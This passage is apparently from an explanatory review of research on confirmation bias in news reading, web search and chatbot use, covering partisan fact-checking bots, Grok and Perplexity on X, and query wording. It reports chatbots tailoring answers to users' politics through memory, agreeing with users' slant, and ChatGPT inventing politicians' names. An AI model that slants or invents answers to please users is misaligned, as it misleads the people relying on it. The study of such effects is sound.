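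Health is a better subject for separating what people want from what they believe, because people often hope their fears are wrong. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, researchers led people to think their health was under threat and found that they then preferred reassuring information. They may have preferred it even when it contradicted what they already believed, though the researchers call this conclusion tentative. If the conclusion is right, some selective reading about health isn't confirmation bias, because people are choosing information that fits their hopes rather than their beliefs.

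### What people read at home

Few people come across a list with equal numbers of articles from each side. Freedman and Sears noticed that most people encounter more agreement than disagreement in their surroundings, so they can end up with one-sided information without choosing it. The internet could make this worse by giving people more partisan outlets, or better by sending everyone to the same large sites.

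Andrew Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, used records of Americans' web browsing in 2015 and 2016 to measure how far each person's news diet leaned left or right. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and about 50% in 2016. Most people in both parties had fairly moderate news diets, and a small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

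These records show what people opened, but a search engine may have led them to it. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Ronald Robertson, Jon Green and colleagues (2023) compared the links Google showed people with the links they followed around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. In both years, the news participants opened came from sources more aligned with their own party than the news Google had shown them. Users' choices therefore contributed more to the partisan slant of what they read than Google's ranking did, although what Google shows also depends on the words people type.

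Social media data are more uneven. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) scored how much Twitter users engaged with ideologically distant media in each quarter around the 2020 election. Among users on the extreme left, 77.3% of the quarterly records contained no such engagement, compared with 12.5% on the extreme right and 2.2% in the centre. So in most groups, nearly all the active users counted had some contact with distant outlets. That contact may not have been friendly, since people also share articles to mock them.

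All of these studies treat a person's news habits as fairly fixed. *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Michael Heseltine, Hennes Barnehl and Magdalena Wojcieszak of how those habits change from day to day. They used nine months of browsing records from 2019, covering more than 27 million visits by 2,462 American adults. The researchers used software to classify whether each article's title was negative towards Democrats or Republicans, and used the main stories of each three-day period to measure which party the news was worse for.

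When the news was bad for their own party, Democrats read as much news as before but switched from politics and economics towards lighter subjects such as sport and entertainment. Republicans read slightly more news, mainly because they turned to conservative outlets. People on both sides stopped reading the news sooner after opening an article that was negative about their own party. Democrats who opened such an article on a mainstream site were slightly more likely to move to a left-leaning one.

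This is better evidence of motivation than a general preference for one outlet, because it compares what people do under different headlines. A Republican who trusts Fox News presumably trusts it about as much from one day to the next, so trust alone can't explain why they turn to it after bad headlines. But someone who hears an accusation against their party may simply want to know the defence, and a friendly outlet is the most likely place to find it. Democrats also ended their sessions slightly sooner after reading articles that were negative about Republicans, so discomfort can't be the only reason that people stop. The study left out everything people read on their phones, and it covered one unusual year, when the first impeachment of Donald Trump made the news consistently worse for Republicans.

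### Is AI a neutral alternative?

Some researchers have hoped that people would accept news from a machine more readily than news from the other side's journalists, because a machine seems to have no party. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, using a conjoint experiment with 2,011 Americans. Conjoint experiments randomly vary several features of each option to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

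Each participant saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts. The posts varied in their source (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News"), stated author, topic, headline slant, and number of likes and comments. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read in full. On average, a post was chosen 50% of the time.

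| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

People treated the AI outlet much like one from the opposing party. They did this on divisive topics such as abortion and less divisive ones such as infrastructure, and even people who generally trusted AI did it. The same headlines appeared under different sources, so their wording can't explain much of the difference.

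People may have avoided "AI News" only because they had never heard of it. The author labels help partly with this problem because they also appeared on posts from familiar outlets. People were 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose a post by a human journalist than one marked as written by AI. When a post from a like-minded outlet carried the AI label, people still trusted it more, but they no longer preferred to read it.

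These results are about articles that an AI wrote and published without being asked. But someone who opens a chatbot has already decided to consult an AI and can question its answers. The experiment suggests that people don't give AI special credit for being neutral, but it provides little evidence about which chatbot they would pick.

### A choice between two fact-checkers

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots to check political headlines, one that leaned left and one that leaned right. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each could search the web, but only outlets that shared its leaning, and was told to reflect that side's principles. Each answer had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite at least three sources, including a professional fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. The rule about fact-checking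 sites kept both bots closer to the facts than their other instructions might have.

The researchers began with 200 recent political headlines, half of them false. They asked 356 people which party each headline would help if it were true, dropped those that helped neither, and drew an even mixture of true and false headlines favouring each side. Then 705 other Americans took part in one of two studies. In the first, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. They asked one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the rest, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. In the second, 293 people chose one of the bots and used it for all eight.

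Participants saw examples of the outlets that each bot would consult, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot, but nobody told them that the bots were liberal or conservative. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot.

Both bots changed people's minds. The table shows the average change in trust, on the five-point scale, after each kind of verdict.

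| Headline | Verdict | Study 1 (used both bots) | Study 2 (chose one bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called it true. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, perhaps because people could tell the verdict was wrong, or because the bots made such mistakes with only a few unusual headlines. The wrong verdicts weren't randomly assigned, so the estimates of their effects are less reliable than those for correct verdicts. Some participants may also have changed their ratings because they thought that was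 the point of consulting a fact-checker.

The bot's politics made little difference to how much people changed their minds. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot was on the participant's side, but the researchers call this effect negligible. The difference was clearer when a bot confirmed a true headline that was politically distant from the participant. Trust then rose less if the participant saw the bot as politically distant too. Neither pattern appeared for false headlines. A conservative who wouldn't have chosen the left bot was still likely to believe it when it said a headline was false.

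This fits the evidence that people usually shift their views towards unwelcome facts when they read them. It also means that selective exposure can occur without resistance to evidence. People may avoid a source but still find it persuasive if they end up using it, in which case their choice of source matters more than anything that happens afterwards.

Following a fact-checker helps only if its verdicts are accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) used fact-checks from a much older version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web. It labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. People who chose to see its fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, although they may have differed in other ways from people who chose not to.

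### What the choice of bot shows

Liberals in He and colleagues' study chose the bot on their own side more often than conservatives did (88.8% compared with 64.2%), but politics affected conservatives' choices more when both groups are compared with moderates. If people had chosen only by politics, moderates should have divided about evenly, but they preferred the left bot by about 3 to 1. Liberals preferred it by about 8 to 1, and conservatives preferred the right bot by about 1.8 to 1. Liberals' odds of choosing the left bot were therefore 2.6 times those of moderates, while conservatives' odds of choosing the right bot were 5.5 times those of moderates.

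People who call themselves moderate may still lean to one side, so they are an imperfect baseline. But they preferred the left bot, so something besides agreement probably attracted people to it. They might have known its outlets better or thought them more careful. The left bot was in fact slightly more accurate. Across the two studies, it correctly judged 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, compared with 80–86% and 85–91% for the right bot.

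Participants chose before using either bot, so they could only guess at accuracy from the outlets' names. Perceived quality could explain the moderates' choice and part of the liberals'. It could also explain the conservatives' choice if they sincerely believe that Fox News is more accurate than MSNBC. This is quite possible, since Zoizner and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged opposing outlets to be less accurate and less trustworthy. If so, the conservatives chose what they thought was the better fact-checker, and any mistake they made was in how they came to trust their outlets.

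The experiment therefore shows selective exposure but not its cause. Telling people each bot's error record before they chose would help identify the cause. If most conservatives still took the bot that made more errors, it would be hard to argue that they only wanted accurate answers. If they switched, they probably chose the original bot because they trusted it.

A rough calculation suggests that someone who picked the less accurate bot because it agreed with them would still get about three-quarters of the benefit of the more accurate one, even with the largest gap in accuracy that the studies allow. In the second study, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust by 1.09 points and wrong ones lowered it by 1.02. If every error was a verdict of "false", a bot that is right 91% of the time would raise trust in a true headline by 0.90 points on average (0.91 × 1.09 − 0.09 × 1.02), and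 one that is right 80% of the time would raise it by 0.67. Using either bot would therefore be much better than checking nothing. These results depend on both bots usually being right, and two partisan bots without access to professional fact-checks could differ much more.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

People on the social network X make a similar choice in public. They can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, or the account of Perplexity, an AI search company, and ask whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025, which were 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true for Perplexity.

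This could partly reflect who posts on X. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found that the site had roughly equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users by 2024, but that Republicans had come to post more. Since asking Grok for a fact-check means writing a post, we should expect more Republicans than Democrats to do it. But both bots' users come from the same population, so this can't explain why Perplexity's lean Democratic.

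Politics is a more likely explanation, although people who choose a chatbot for political reasons may not expect different answers from it. Musk advertised Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and a Democrat might avoid it just because they dislike him. Companies have also tried to sell chatbots to conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gives the examples of Gab AI and Truth Search, which conservative social media companies built to counter what they see as liberal bias.

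A chatbot's reputation can also differ from its answers. According to Stanford GSB, researchers showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 AI models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, adds that people rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. At about that time, Renault and colleagues were finding that the people asking Grok for fact-checks were mostly Republicans. If those ratings also applied to Grok's replies on X, many of these users were choosing Grok more because its brand suited their politics than because its answers did.

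More recent evidence about Grok is harder to interpret. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which a research team called Convovo asked newer models whom to vote for in 479 American elections and told them not to avoid the question. When Grok 4.7 chose a major-party candidate, it picked the Republican 91.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97.4% of the time. But the team used the access that companies sell to software developers. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to answer the same question, so most users would never see this difference. Grok also refused far more often when the team turned off its web search and listed the candidates. In 441 of the 479 elections, it refused all three times it was asked.

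There are other reasons to be cautious about treating a request on X as a choice of a trusted source. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 requests made to Grok in several languages from March to May 2025. Of the people who made them, 76.8% did so only once, and four-fifths of the requests were replies in an existing conversation. Many of these people may have tagged Grok because they had seen others use it, and some may have wanted to win an argument in front of an audience. Bobek and colleagues classed 12.5% of requests as debate, which includes asking for supporting arguments. Someone who wants to persuade an opponent might even do better with a bot that the opponent trusts.

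The choice between the two bots could matter more on X than it did in He and colleagues' experiment. Renault and colleagues found that when both bots rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. Neither bot was clearly better on 100 posts that human fact-checkers had also rated. Grok on X agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through developer tools did better than the bot on X. These figures are from 2025, and both companies have since released newer models.

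Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. In He and colleagues' studies, people mostly followed both bots, whichever side they thought the bot was on. The most likely reason for the difference is that Grok and its owner are famous, whereas He and colleagues' participants had never encountered either bot before and had only a short list of outlets to judge it by. If so, experiments with unbranded bots will tend to underestimate how much people's feelings about a company affect whether they believe its chatbot.

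### Choosing sides within one chatbot

A single chatbot can give arguments for either side, so most people can find agreement without switching to another one. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT, on topics such as immigration. The first looked at what participants typed, in two samples of just over 500 people, and found limited evidence that they sought agreement and no evidence that they avoided disagreement.

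Participants were more selective once they had seen output from ChatGPT. In the second study, 970 people received an answer that agreed with their views, disagreed with them or was balanced. They found the disagreeing answers least credible, and afterwards looked for more information that supported their own side. This resembles the 1981 experiment on the store manager, in which people chose more one-sidedly after reading arguments against their decision. In the third study, 495 people saw previews of arguments from ChatGPT and chose to read more of those that agreed with them.

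The low credibility ratings could come from prior beliefs alone, like Anna's doubts about the study that found coffee harmful. The search that followed is more interesting, but it may not show bias either, since someone who has just read the case against their view may want to hear the reply before making up their mind. Researchers could test whether people want to compare both cases or want reassurance by checking whether they also look for the other side after an answer that agrees with them. People who want reassurance would have little reason to do so.

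A chatbot's answers can also become more agreeable to a user without the user choosing anything. ChatGPT's memory feature lets it draw on a person's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports early results from an audit of 160 American users in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it.

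With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, and the judges found no substantial difference in its sources or tone. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A shift this small would be hard for a user to notice, and it is much smaller than the gap between Fox News and MSNBC. But viewers of either channel usually know which way it leans, whereas two neighbours who both use ChatGPT would probably assume they have the same source.

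## How prior beliefs shape the questions people ask chatbots

Two people who use the same chatbot with its memory off can still get different answers, because they may word their questions differently. If one asks about the benefits of coffee and the other about its risks, both answers could be accurate, and each person could still become more confident in what they already thought.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, describe a two-step process. People's beliefs influence their search terms, and a search engine or chatbot designed to give relevant results then returns information that fits those terms. The paper reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Most used Google because, as Oleg Urminsky explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), the project began years ago as research on search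 engines. The later studies added chatbots.

The paper opens with an example from the weeks between the 2020 US presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration. The more Republican a state's voters were, the more often its Google users searched for "Trump won" or "Trump win" rather than the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53). The correlation is only suggestive, because someone might search for "Trump won" after hearing a rumour they didn't believe.

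### From beliefs to search terms

In a more direct test, Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as whether caffeine is healthy and whether crime would rise. Participants then wrote the term they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated each term from 1 to 7. For caffeine, 1 meant more about health risks and 7 meant more about benefits. The researchers counted any term not rated 4 as narrow.

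Between 9% and 34% of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic, so most people asked something neutral. But on all six topics, the terms leaned towards what people already believed, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

People may word a search differently in a survey than at home, so Leung and Urminsky also looked at the 73 caffeine-related terms that people enter into Google at least 1,000 times a month. Coders rated 26% of these as narrow, almost the same as the 25% in the survey.

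Some news coverage greatly exaggerated these results. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* reported that 90% of people unknowingly phrase their searches in ways that reinforce what they believe. The mistake probably comes from a separate finding that about 10% of participants, or fewer, reported searching to confirm a belief. Most of the others used neutral search terms, so they can't be counted as confirming their beliefs unknowingly.

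### From search terms to beliefs

In the next six studies, Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search changes what people believe. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions.

In every study, people's views ended up leaning towards the term they had searched for. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant caffeine was healthier, people who searched for its benefits averaged 5.06, people who searched for its risks averaged 3.51, and people who searched for both averaged 4.43.

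Participants might have given the answer that the assigned term suggested, without learning anything from the results. To check this, the researchers told 251 other people that they were seeing results for benefits, risks or both, but showed everyone the same balanced results. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the content of the results seems to have caused the effect.

In another experiment, which was closer to ordinary searching, participants chose a food or drink and entered their own search term into what they thought was a new search engine. Whatever they typed, it showed them Google's results for either the benefits or the risks of their choice. Those who saw benefits rated it healthier than those who saw risks did (4.30 versus 3.62). The paper gives the effect size as 1.97, which would be very large, but its other statistics imply about 0.35. The spread of the ratings within each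 group was close to 1.97, so Leung and Urminsky seem to have printed that number by mistake.

They then repeated four of the experiments with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. Each of the 774 participants read ChatGPT's answer to one of the opposite queries, without typing anything themselves. Their beliefs again differed in the direction of the query. The table compares the results for each topic.

| Topic | Share of people's own terms that were narrow | Correlation between belief and term | Effect of opposite terms on Google (d) | Effect of opposite queries to ChatGPT 3.5 (d) |
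|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | Unclear |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effect of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Food or drink of the person's choice | Not given | 0.34 | About 0.35 (corrected) | Not tested |

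The paper gives ChatGPT's effect for caffeine as 0.1, which is probably another misprint, because it also reports that the result was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). With about 97 people in each group, a p-value that low would require an effect of at least 0.48.

ChatGPT's answers affected beliefs even though they mentioned the other side. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, ended by warning that too much caffeine can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that ChatGPT tended to give about three paragraphs of detail on what the user had asked, then a short caveat. He agreed when the host, Hal Weitzman, compared the caveat to the small print on medicines. Readers seem to respond to how much of the answer supports each side, so adding a disclaimer at the end does little to balance its effect.

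The effect can also influence what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search Google for the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them choose a caffeinated or decaffeinated energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. The students chose straight after reading, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

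### How much the wording can explain

Beliefs accounted for roughly 2–12% of the variation in how slanted people's search terms were (correlations between 0.13 and 0.34). Most people wrote neutral terms, which weakened the correlations, so these figures understate how closely the slanted terms followed beliefs. But the neutral terms matter for estimating how much the narrow search effect divides people in practice.

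As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of the people who think caffeine is healthy search only for its benefits, a quarter of those who think it is unhealthy search only for its risks, and everyone else searches for both. If searching affected them as it affected people in the Google experiment, those who started out thinking caffeine is healthy would average 4.59 afterwards, and those who thought it unhealthy would average 4.20. That gap of 0.39 is a quarter of the gap between people the researchers told to search for opposite terms. It would be even smaller if some of the one-sided searches went against people's beliefs.

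Leung and Urminsky tested the whole sequence in a study of 751 people, who rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after searching. Half used their own words and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, people who had started one point higher on the scale finished 0.64 points higher on average. The slant of their search terms explained only 0.045 points of this, or about 7%. Among people who all used the balanced term, the figure was 0.55 instead of 0.64. (The paper's direct test puts the difference at 0.14, which is still small.)

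Most of the link between old and new beliefs therefore had nothing to do with wording. People kept much of what they had believed even after searching for the same thing as everyone else, which is often reasonable, since one page of results shouldn't outweigh everything a person already knows. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* also found that participants' beliefs hardly changed during a health search task. The bigger difference was in which pages they opened. In the negatively biased group, people with low scores for online health literacy opened fewer pages that contradicted their beliefs than a neutral group did, while high scorers opened more.

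Narrow queries can strongly affect the people who type them, but their average effect across all users is modest because most people don't type them.

### What helps: changing the user or changing the answer

Leung and Urminsky found no evidence that searching again corrects for one-sided results, as it could if users noticed the problem. In a study of 130 people, they prompted half to make a second search about caffeine in their own words. The correlation between starting and final beliefs was 0.73 in this group and 0.58 among people who searched once. A benefit from the second search would have lowered the correlation, though the study was small enough to miss a slight one.

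Asking people to imagine the opposite search worked better. In another study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before rating their beliefs, some considered how those beliefs might have differed if they had used the other search term. Others got this question only after the rating. The gap in beliefs between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points among people asked before the rating, about half the 1.67 points among those asked after.

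General advice on writing prompts seems less promising. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested prompt guidance while people judged pieces of information with or without an AI's help. In preliminary results, neither the guidance nor the AI significantly changed how much people favoured information that fitted their beliefs. The AI was better than the human groups at picking out credible information, so participants could have done better by relying on it more.

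Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the search results people saw. They built a search engine that could secretly replace a participant's results with those for a different term. In a study of 333 people, those who saw results about caffeine's benefits were the most positive about it afterwards, followed by those who saw a balanced set. People who saw results about risks and people who saw results for their own search terms were the least positive. The most popular caffeine searches on Google also return more negative pages than a balanced search does. Even a search that seems neutral may therefore return mostly negative pages about caffeine, whatever the user believes.

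In a second study, 770 people searched for information on how thinking abilities change with age. Those who saw balanced results became more positive about ageing than those who saw results for their own terms (3.88 compared with 3.28). A third study alternated results for the user's own term with results for a balanced one. The 193 participants again became more positive about caffeine, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

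In the last study, which used a chatbot, Leung and Urminsky asked 793 people to write a question about how age affects mental abilities. ChatGPT received each question with hidden instructions to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced answer with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both sets of instructions limited the answer to about 250 words. People who read the balanced answer rated the effects of age more positively than those who read the other answer (3.98 versus 3.40).

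Participants also rated the broad answers as no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones. The search engine studies found the same, which is encouraging for companies that worry about annoying their users. The chatbot study had 793 participants, probably enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so any loss of perceived quality was likely small. But each person saw only one kind of answer. People might prefer the narrow answers if they could compare the two, or grow tired of hearing both sides every day.

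The researchers describe the broader answers as promoting belief updating, but in the last few studies they compared only the two groups' average beliefs afterwards. A higher average could mean that pessimists changed their minds, or that everyone became slightly more positive. A higher average also doesn't show that people became more accurate. If some abilities tend to decline with age, an answer that gives pros and cons equal attention might leave people too optimistic. The researchers did not compare people's beliefs with the evidence on ageing, and only the narrow instructions mentioned accuracy.

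Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader answers are not always better. Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opens does not need to know its height, and someone who asks where Barack Obama was born could be worse off if a broad search brings in conspiracy theories. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that broadening helps only if the extra information is as good as the rest. He and Leung would like search engines and chatbots to let users easily ask for broader results, perhaps with a button. In one of their surveys, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in using such a button, though many people say they would use a feature but then don't.

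### Did people want a one-sided answer?

In four of the studies, Leung and Urminsky asked participants why they had chosen their search terms. Only 5–11% said they were looking for evidence to confirm their beliefs. When the researchers excluded these people, the results barely changed. The correlation between beliefs and search terms for people's chosen foods, for instance, fell only from 0.34 to 0.31. Leung told Scientific American that people often pick terms that reflect their beliefs "without realizing it".

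Such answers are weak evidence about motives. People may not want to admit that they were looking for agreement, and in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, they would not notice that they were doing so. The answers do suggest that few people deliberately build a case, as someone might before an argument with a friend. Leung and Urminsky also picked topics on which they expected people to want information. Urminsky said the answers would be quite different for hot-button political issues.

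Their experiments provide better evidence than the self-reports. When the researchers assigned the search terms, participants' wishes could not have influenced the wording, yet their beliefs still changed. Participants knew what they had searched for but apparently failed to allow for how one-sided the results would be. Asking them to imagine the opposite search worked, which also suggests that many had not thought of it. Similarly, Wason's students rarely tried numbers that broke their own rule.

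In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, researchers studied a false belief about Korean residents of Japan and tried to change people's goals by telling some participants to search for information that would confirm what they were inclined to think. Searching online reduced the false belief on average, whatever goal people had. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it. Being told to seek confirmation is different from wanting it, but this result is evidence against the idea that looking for support usually leaves people more wrong. The effect may depend on what people find, and in this case the web seems to have contained good corrections. The same searches also made people feel more negative towards South Korea and Korean residents.

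A slanted query may also be sensible. A man who already knows that coffee keeps him awake might search for "caffeine negative effects" to learn what else to watch for, and a balanced answer would waste his time. His only mistake would be to treat the resulting list as an answer to whether coffee is good for him overall.

Researchers could learn more about motives by studying people whose hopes and beliefs conflict, such as people who love coffee but suspect it harms them. If they ask mostly about harms, beliefs influence their questions more than hopes do, and if they ask mostly about benefits, hopes have more influence. The correlations Leung and Urminsky report relate queries only to beliefs, so they cannot separate the influence of beliefs from that of hopes.

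### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

People usually type a few words into a search engine but write to a chatbot in sentences, which leaves more room for their opinions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether this makes their questions more one-sided. They asked 115 Americans to research one of three political topics, such as student loan forgiveness, and write a short essay. Each participant had to make at least three queries, using either an ordinary search engine or one of two GPT-4 chatbots, only one of which cited its sources. All three tools drew on the same 47 documents, with a similar number on each side.

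The researchers classified each query as consistent with the person's view, opposed to it or neutral, then subtracted the share of opposed queries from the share of consistent ones. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for people using the search engine, 15.0 for those using the chatbot without citations and 16.2 for those using the chatbot with citations. Citations therefore did not make people's questions more balanced.

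Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a difference of 15 percentage points amounts to only about half a query per person. Around three-quarters of all queries were neutral. Participants' stated attitudes and the balance of their essays did not differ between the tools.

After the search, participants read one new article on each side. On a five-point scale, search engine users agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. The gap was 1.8 points for users of the chatbot without citations and 1.9 for users of the chatbot with citations. Sharma and colleagues see this as a sign of polarisation. But it would be surprising if a difference of half a query had such a large effect when attitudes did not change. Each group had only about 40 people, and nobody measured how they would have judged the articles before searching.

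Search engine users may have been just as selective when choosing which results to open. On average, they clicked on 4.48 links to articles that matched their views and 3.28 to articles that did not. As a share of those clicks, the difference is about 15 percentage points, close to the difference in the chatbot users' queries. A chatbot combines its sources into one answer and leaves no links to choose between, so users may show their preferences mainly in how they word their questions. If so, a chatbot might not make people more one-sided overall, but the wording of their questions would have more influence.

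In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built chatbots that were instructed to favour one side and drew only on neutral documents and documents from that side. They assigned 148 new participants to a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with their views, and compared these participants with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment.

| Chatbot | Consistent minus opposed queries | Consistent minus opposed sentences in essay | Change in attitude towards the person's original side (six-point scale) |
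|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9% | 51.7% | +0.27 |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 34.8% | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the user | 12.3% | 15.6% | +0.08 |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them, but a chatbot that disagreed with them made almost no difference. Following the conversation may explain part of this. One participant seemed to be accepting a suggestion when they wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. But if people were only following the conversation, a chatbot that disagreed with them should have drawn them towards questions about the other side. People seem to follow a chatbot more readily towards a side they like, or one they already know what to ask about.

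The chatbot that disagreed with participants made their essays more balanced, which suggests that they used opposing material even when they had not asked for more of it. They also seemed to have trouble noticing when a chatbot was biased towards their own views. They rated the chatbot that agreed with them as only slightly more biased in their favour than the neutral one, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So the people who asked the most slanted questions had little reason to think they needed to correct for bias.

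### When a plausible answer goes unchecked

A user who accepts a false answer may have no reason to ask a second question. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) studied this in *The Chat-Chamber Effect* by asking 114 people in India and Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQIA+ politicians had held office in their country. About half used ChatGPT 3.5 and the rest used Google, and all of them wrote their own queries.

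Only 3 of the 25 Indian participants who used ChatGPT got a correct answer about members of state assemblies, compared with 24 of the 25 who used Google. Of the other ChatGPT users, 16 got the false answer that there had never been such a member, and 6 got invented names.

In interviews with 23 of the participants, few of those who had used ChatGPT said they had checked its answers. Some found reasons to believe the answers. One had never heard of the politician ChatGPT named, but thought the claim must be true because the election date fell within the period covered by ChatGPT's training data. India had no openly LGBTQIA+ members of parliament, but another participant said ChatGPT's figure of four seemed normal, given growing acceptance where they lived.

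Jacob and colleagues call this a "chat-chamber", in which people accept wrong information because it fits their views and they trust the chatbot. The interviews support the role of trust better than the role of prior views. Participants often said that ChatGPT was quick, detailed and clear, and that checking would be tedious. People who used Google had to compare several websites to find an answer at all, which partly explains why they checked more. The most common false answer in India was that no such politician had ever been elected to a state assembly, which a supporter of LGBTQIA+ rights would be unlikely to welcome.

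The study also cannot show that beliefs affected people's questions, because the researchers did not collect the prompts. Most of the interviewees were university-educated people in their twenties, and over half described themselves as liberal. To tell whether people accept a chatbot's answers because they trust it or because they already agree, researchers would need to give them some false answers that suit their views and some that contradict them, then count how often they check each kind.

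### What people type to chatbots

Real conversations would be the best evidence of how people word their questions. The closest available study is *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024, the researchers asked 937 American adults to talk to GPT-4o about one of six topics, such as vaccines or artificial sweeteners, and collected links to the conversations. 747 conversations were usable, and they contained 4,154 prompts.

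Most people asked plain questions. Only 6.2% of prompts used any of eight techniques that OpenAI recommends, such as providing context, asking for references or telling ChatGPT to answer as an expert. Among the people whose conversations the researchers could read, 24% used at least one technique. The paper reports 19.1% because it counts everyone recruited. More educated people and those who leaned Democratic used these techniques more. Xue and colleagues also cite a study of logs from Google's Bard, an earlier chatbot, in which fewer than 6% of prompts showed signs of such techniques.

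Even a plainly worded prompt can take a side. In a study by Xue and colleagues, one participant wrote "I need some convincing information to tell others how awful artificial sweeteners are", and another asked "Why do you defend illegal immigration?" The study did not count how many prompts took a side, so these examples show only that such prompts occur. The task may also have encouraged them, because participants had to imagine preparing for a discussion with neighbours, and people preparing for a discussion may want arguments more than people who are just curious do.

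Anyone can ask a chatbot for the strongest case against their view, but few people seem to give it special instructions of any kind. A company that relies on users to ask for balanced answers will probably help mainly the educated minority who already know how.

### Do newer models follow the user's slant?

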